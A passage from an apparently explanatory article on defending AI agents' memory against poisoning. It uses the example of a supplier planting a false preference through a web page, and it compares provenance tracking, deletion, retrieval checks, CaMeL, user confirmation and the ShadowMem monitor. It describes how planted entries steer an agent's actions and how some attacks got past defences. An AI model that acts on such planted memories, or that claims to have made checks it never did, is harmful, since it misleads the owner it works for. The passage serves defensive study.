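| "Get three quotes for every order." | The owner | Trusted | Yes |
| "User prefers Norrick for packaging." | Norrick's page | Untrusted | No |
| "The other supplier delivers in two days." | The other page | Untrusted | No |

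If memory is stored as a single summary, one web page makes all of it untrusted, including the owner's instructions. The rule then stops Norrick, but it also stops the assistant from acting on the instruction to get three quotes. With separate entries, the assistant can still follow the owner's instructions and use the delivery time as information when it compares suppliers.

The loss grows quickly with the number of items summarised. If each item in a session has an independent 10% chance of coming from an untrusted source, a summary of ten items stays trusted with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the items are stored separately, 90% of them stay trusted on average.

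Separating entries by source is harder than the table suggests, because a language model usually writes them with the whole session in its context window. Norrick's page could lead it to write "The owner prefers Norrick" and label the owner as the source. It is safest to treat everything the model could see as a source of each entry, but then the entries are as untrusted as a summary of the whole session. A developer can avoid this by extracting memories from each source in a separate model call, so that the call that writes the owner's entries never reads a supplier's page. This takes more calls, and the system would lose facts that depend on both sources.

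#### Signatures and links

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory store that signs each entry cryptographically and keeps the signatures in a log that makes later changes detectable. A graph links each entry to the ones a model derived it from, and each link has a weight that estimates how much the source contributed. Links below a cut-off can be ignored, so a page that contributed almost nothing need not taint a long summary. But Lin and colleagues point out that the protection holds only while the links that matter stay above the cut-off. The link to an attacker's short but decisive sentence might fall below it.

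The extra work takes less than a millisecond per operation on the most common path, but Louck objects that MemLineage never lets legitimate information from an untrusted source influence an action. For example, if Norrick's page lists a minimum order of 200 boxes, the assistant should be able to order 200. Louck's own rule ties an entry's authority to its original source, so summarising the entry can't raise its authority, but the user or another trusted party can raise it by endorsing the entry.

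Rules that merely distrust outside sources have a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements evaded content filters. Giving entries from untrusted sources a lower rank restored accuracy in some conditions but could also push out true entries from those sources.

#### Expiry

Expiry limits an attack without having to identify it. If an entry's timer never restarts, the entry is deleted on a fixed date. Lin and colleagues warn that policies which keep frequently or recently used entries can preserve hostile ones and discard genuine ones. Under such a policy, Norrick's note would last as long as the owner kept buying boxes, while a genuine instruction about an annual tax form might expire before its second use.

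### Finding what grew from a planted entry

Deleting the false preference doesn't remove the true note about Norrick's delivery or any skill for buying boxes that the assistant made from the order. The system therefore has to follow the links from Norrick's page to every entry derived from it, including those that don't contain the original claim.

Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that does this with encryption. It records every source available to the model when it wrote an entry. Deleting a source makes the contents of all its recorded descendants unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and its current keys. Ameur and colleagues tested the effects of such deletion by removing 1% of the turns (individual messages) from ten long conversations.

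| How the system wrote memories | Derived memories lost | Question-answering score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One summary for each session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Separate memories from four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

The score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The figure for four-turn groups is close to the expected loss of about 3.9%, since a memory that depends on four turns survives the random deletion of 1% of all turns with probability 0.99⁴. Separate entries therefore prevent one page from making everything untrusted and one deletion from removing almost everything.

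Deletion can also remove too much. The delivery note is true, and the owner may need it for her accounts. The skill might include a correction she made herself. Lin and colleagues describe a repair method that keeps entries with independent support and has the agent redo only the steps that depended on the faulty ones. It made immediate recovery better and more efficient, but some faults came back.

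ChronoMem, another system in the survey, restores the whole memory to an earlier state. If that state predates the attack, nothing needs to be traced. For the small business, restoring a snapshot from February would remove Norrick's claim and everything derived from it, but also every genuine preference saved since. The orders already placed would remain, because neither restoring a snapshot nor deleting entries can undo what the agent has done outside its memory.

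A claim may survive a clean-up even if searches no longer return it. MemCut, a test of deletion, checks what ordinary retrieval returns. Separately, it gives a model the surviving entries directly to see whether the model can reconstruct the deleted information. An owner could check similarly by asking the assistant which supplier it would choose and why.

### At retrieval: comparing entries

A planted entry may stand out beside genuine ones on the same subject. A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, retrieves related memories and has a model reason separately from each. If the reasoning from one memory differs from the rest, the system treats that memory as an anomaly. It stores a lesson about the detected attack and uses that lesson in later decisions.

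*MemForm* (2026) adapted this method to its own benchmark. The adapted version quarantined memories with a divergence score above 0.5 and turned them into negative lessons. It skipped the check when there was only one memory to examine, because there was nothing to compare it with. Norrick's note could easily be the only memory about a preferred packaging supplier, in which case it would not be checked.

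According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few entries, such as MemoryGraft, but fails when an attacker fills the store with consistent false ones. The planted entries then form the consensus, and a genuine entry may look like the anomaly. If an owner changes her mind, her new preference could also look like an anomaly, since it would disagree with several old notes.

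*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped over 95% of attacks and reduced the system's throughput by about 15%. These figures may be unreliable, because the survey credits the method to the wrong authors and describes it as a check before memories are written, whereas Lin and colleagues describe a comparison when memories are retrieved.

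#### Voting over random subsets

*SMSR* (2026) combines signed memory entries with a majority vote. The signatures stopped every attack in which someone added an unsigned entry to the store. They can't detect a planted claim that the agent itself writes, because the system signs that entry like any other. For such cases, SMSR has the model answer several times, each time with a different random selection of memories, and takes the majority answer.

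Suppose the store has 20 entries, one of them planted, and each of five runs uses five entries chosen at random. The planted entry appears in any one run with probability 5/20, or 0.25. To win the vote, it has to appear in at least three of the five:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

This 10.4% equals the upper limit that SMSR gives for a store of 20 entries and five runs, and the attack's measured success rate was 8.0%. In a smaller store, the limit was 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%, so the protection depends heavily on having enough other entries. When the agent wrote the planted entry itself after an attacker's queries, SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials.

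The calculation is the same for a true entry as for a planted one. If the owner does prefer Norrick and said so once, her preference would reach only a quarter of the runs and usually lose a vote on whom to ask. Voting therefore works better for questions that many memories are relevant to, such as whether a procedure is safe, than for personal preferences that appear once.

#### Returning fewer entries

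Pulipaka and colleagues placed each planted memory among 40 to 60 entries and compared searches that returned 15 entries with narrower ones that returned five. For memories meant to change the assistant's conversation, the narrower search cut retrieval on unrelated requests from 34–44% to 3–6%. On related requests, retrieval fell only from at least 97% to at least 90%. A request for box quotes is closely related to a packaging preference, so a narrower search would keep Norrick out of most unrelated conversations but would do little to keep it out of the one about box quotes.

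The embedding search returned planted memories aimed at an agent's actions on at least 98% of unrelated requests, even when limited to five results. When a language model chose the relevant memories instead, the rate was 13% to 19%. Selection by a model takes more compute, but here it was clearly better at leaving out unrelated operational instructions.

### Before action: separating control from data

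CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, assumes that hostile text will reach the system and limits what that text can influence. One language model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a small program that sets out the tool calls. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before each tool call.

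If the owner asks the assistant to compare four suppliers, the first model plans to open four pages, extract the delivery terms and show a table. A command on Norrick's page can't add a step to this plan, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the page. Unlike training on the instruction hierarchy or structured queries, CaMeL doesn't depend on a model recognising the command and ignoring it.

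CaMeL can still allow false data within an approved step. In April, the plan might be to look up the preferred packaging supplier in memory and send it a request for a quote. If the lookup returns Norrick, the request goes to Norrick without any change to the plan. The interpreter can catch this if it has a record that the value came from a web page and a rule forbids using such values as recipients.

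That knowledge has to outlive the March session, which calls for three additions:

- The store must save each value's source with the value and protect that record from changes by the model.
- Summaries and other derived entries must inherit the restrictions of their sources, as in the least-trusted rule.
- The planning model must not receive untrusted memories as part of its instructions.

The last condition is hard to meet when memory is always loaded. If the software puts Norrick's note in the system prompt, the note reaches the model that CaMeL keeps away from untrusted text. A developer could put only memories from the user's own messages in the system prompt and leave the rest for the second model. The system would also need a way to approve entries, or the assistant could never act on a useful recommendation from a web page.

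#### Asking the user

PerMIT, which Lin and colleagues also describe, requires the user to confirm the exact value for a specific tool when a value from outside content is about to affect a call to that tool. The owner might approve Norrick as the recipient of a quote request without approving it as the recipient of a payment. A formal proof covers the basic version for one user, but an extension that accepts community endorsements needs further assumptions about probability.

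Exactness matters because a vague "yes" can authorise the wrong thing, as Rehberger's attack on Gemini showed. A useful confirmation would also name the source: "I read on Norrick's website that you prefer Norrick. Should I treat this as your preference?" The owner can answer that easily. If the assistant asks only whether to contact Norrick, she may approve because the choice seems reasonable, without learning that the assistant is relying on a false preference.

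People also stop reading questions that appear too often. Keeping entries separate helps, because the assistant then needs to ask only about those with an outside source. Asking once, when an entry is first about to influence an action, would probably tire the user less than asking at every write. But if the user approves a false entry by mistake, the entry gains authority it didn't have before.

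Some claims are better checked against a record than with the user. For example, the assistant may have a false memory of having already verified Norrick's prices. Proof-of-Execution Memory, a 2026 design by Rahman and Kim, lets an agent skip such a check only if the software that runs the tools has stored a receipt showing that the check was already done.

#### Shadow memory

A separate memory can also act as a guard. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built a system called ShadowMem for attacks that unfold over many steps of one task. Before each action, a small model updates a private record of the user's aim and any warning signs, then decides whether the action may go ahead:

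m_t = M(m_(t−1), s_(t−1))

d_t = J(a_t | m_t)

Here m_t is the shadow memory at step t, s_(t−1) is what happened in the previous step, a_t is the agent's proposed action, and d_t is the decision to approve or reject it. M updates the memory and J evaluates the action. The agent never receives the shadow memory.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on banking and Slack tasks with planted text that adapted as the task went on. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 92.9% to 98.2% of the time on three models. With ShadowMem, none succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points. The three models, including GPT-4o-mini, were old and were chosen partly because they were easy to attack.

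Training was essential. In a separate test with hostile users, the untrained version rejected every action, so it blocked every attack but completed no ordinary tasks. After training, 8.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 94.4% of ordinary tasks. When attackers could read the shadow memory and used a stronger model to rewrite their requests, 25.0% of attacks succeeded.

In one successful attack that Wang and colleagues examined, the attacker stopped giving orders and supplied innocent explanations that nothing in the record could contradict. Nothing in the record could contradict Norrick's claim either. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude memory poisoning from their threat model, and ShadowMem begins each task with an empty record. In April, its record would contain the request for quotes and the message to a packaging supplier, but not the page from March. ShadowMem could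 help only if it tracked where each memory came from and kept that information across sessions.

#### Limits on what the agent can do

Limits on an agent's actions can work even if nobody recognises the planted text. Lin and colleagues list several systems that restrict which tools an agent can use, separate its applications from each other, or allow outside content to pass only in fixed types, such as a number or a date. A rule that payments can go only to accounts the owner has entered personally would block a payment to a planted account number, however convincing the memory looked.

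Such limits do less against a supplier that wants an advantage in an ordinary transaction. The owner asked for quotes, Norrick sells boxes, and the assistant's permissions allow it to message Norrick. Requiring quotes from three suppliers for every order, with the rule enforced in ordinary code, would help more. The assistant might still treat Norrick as the owner's preferred supplier, but it would also have to ask two competitors, and the owner would see their prices.
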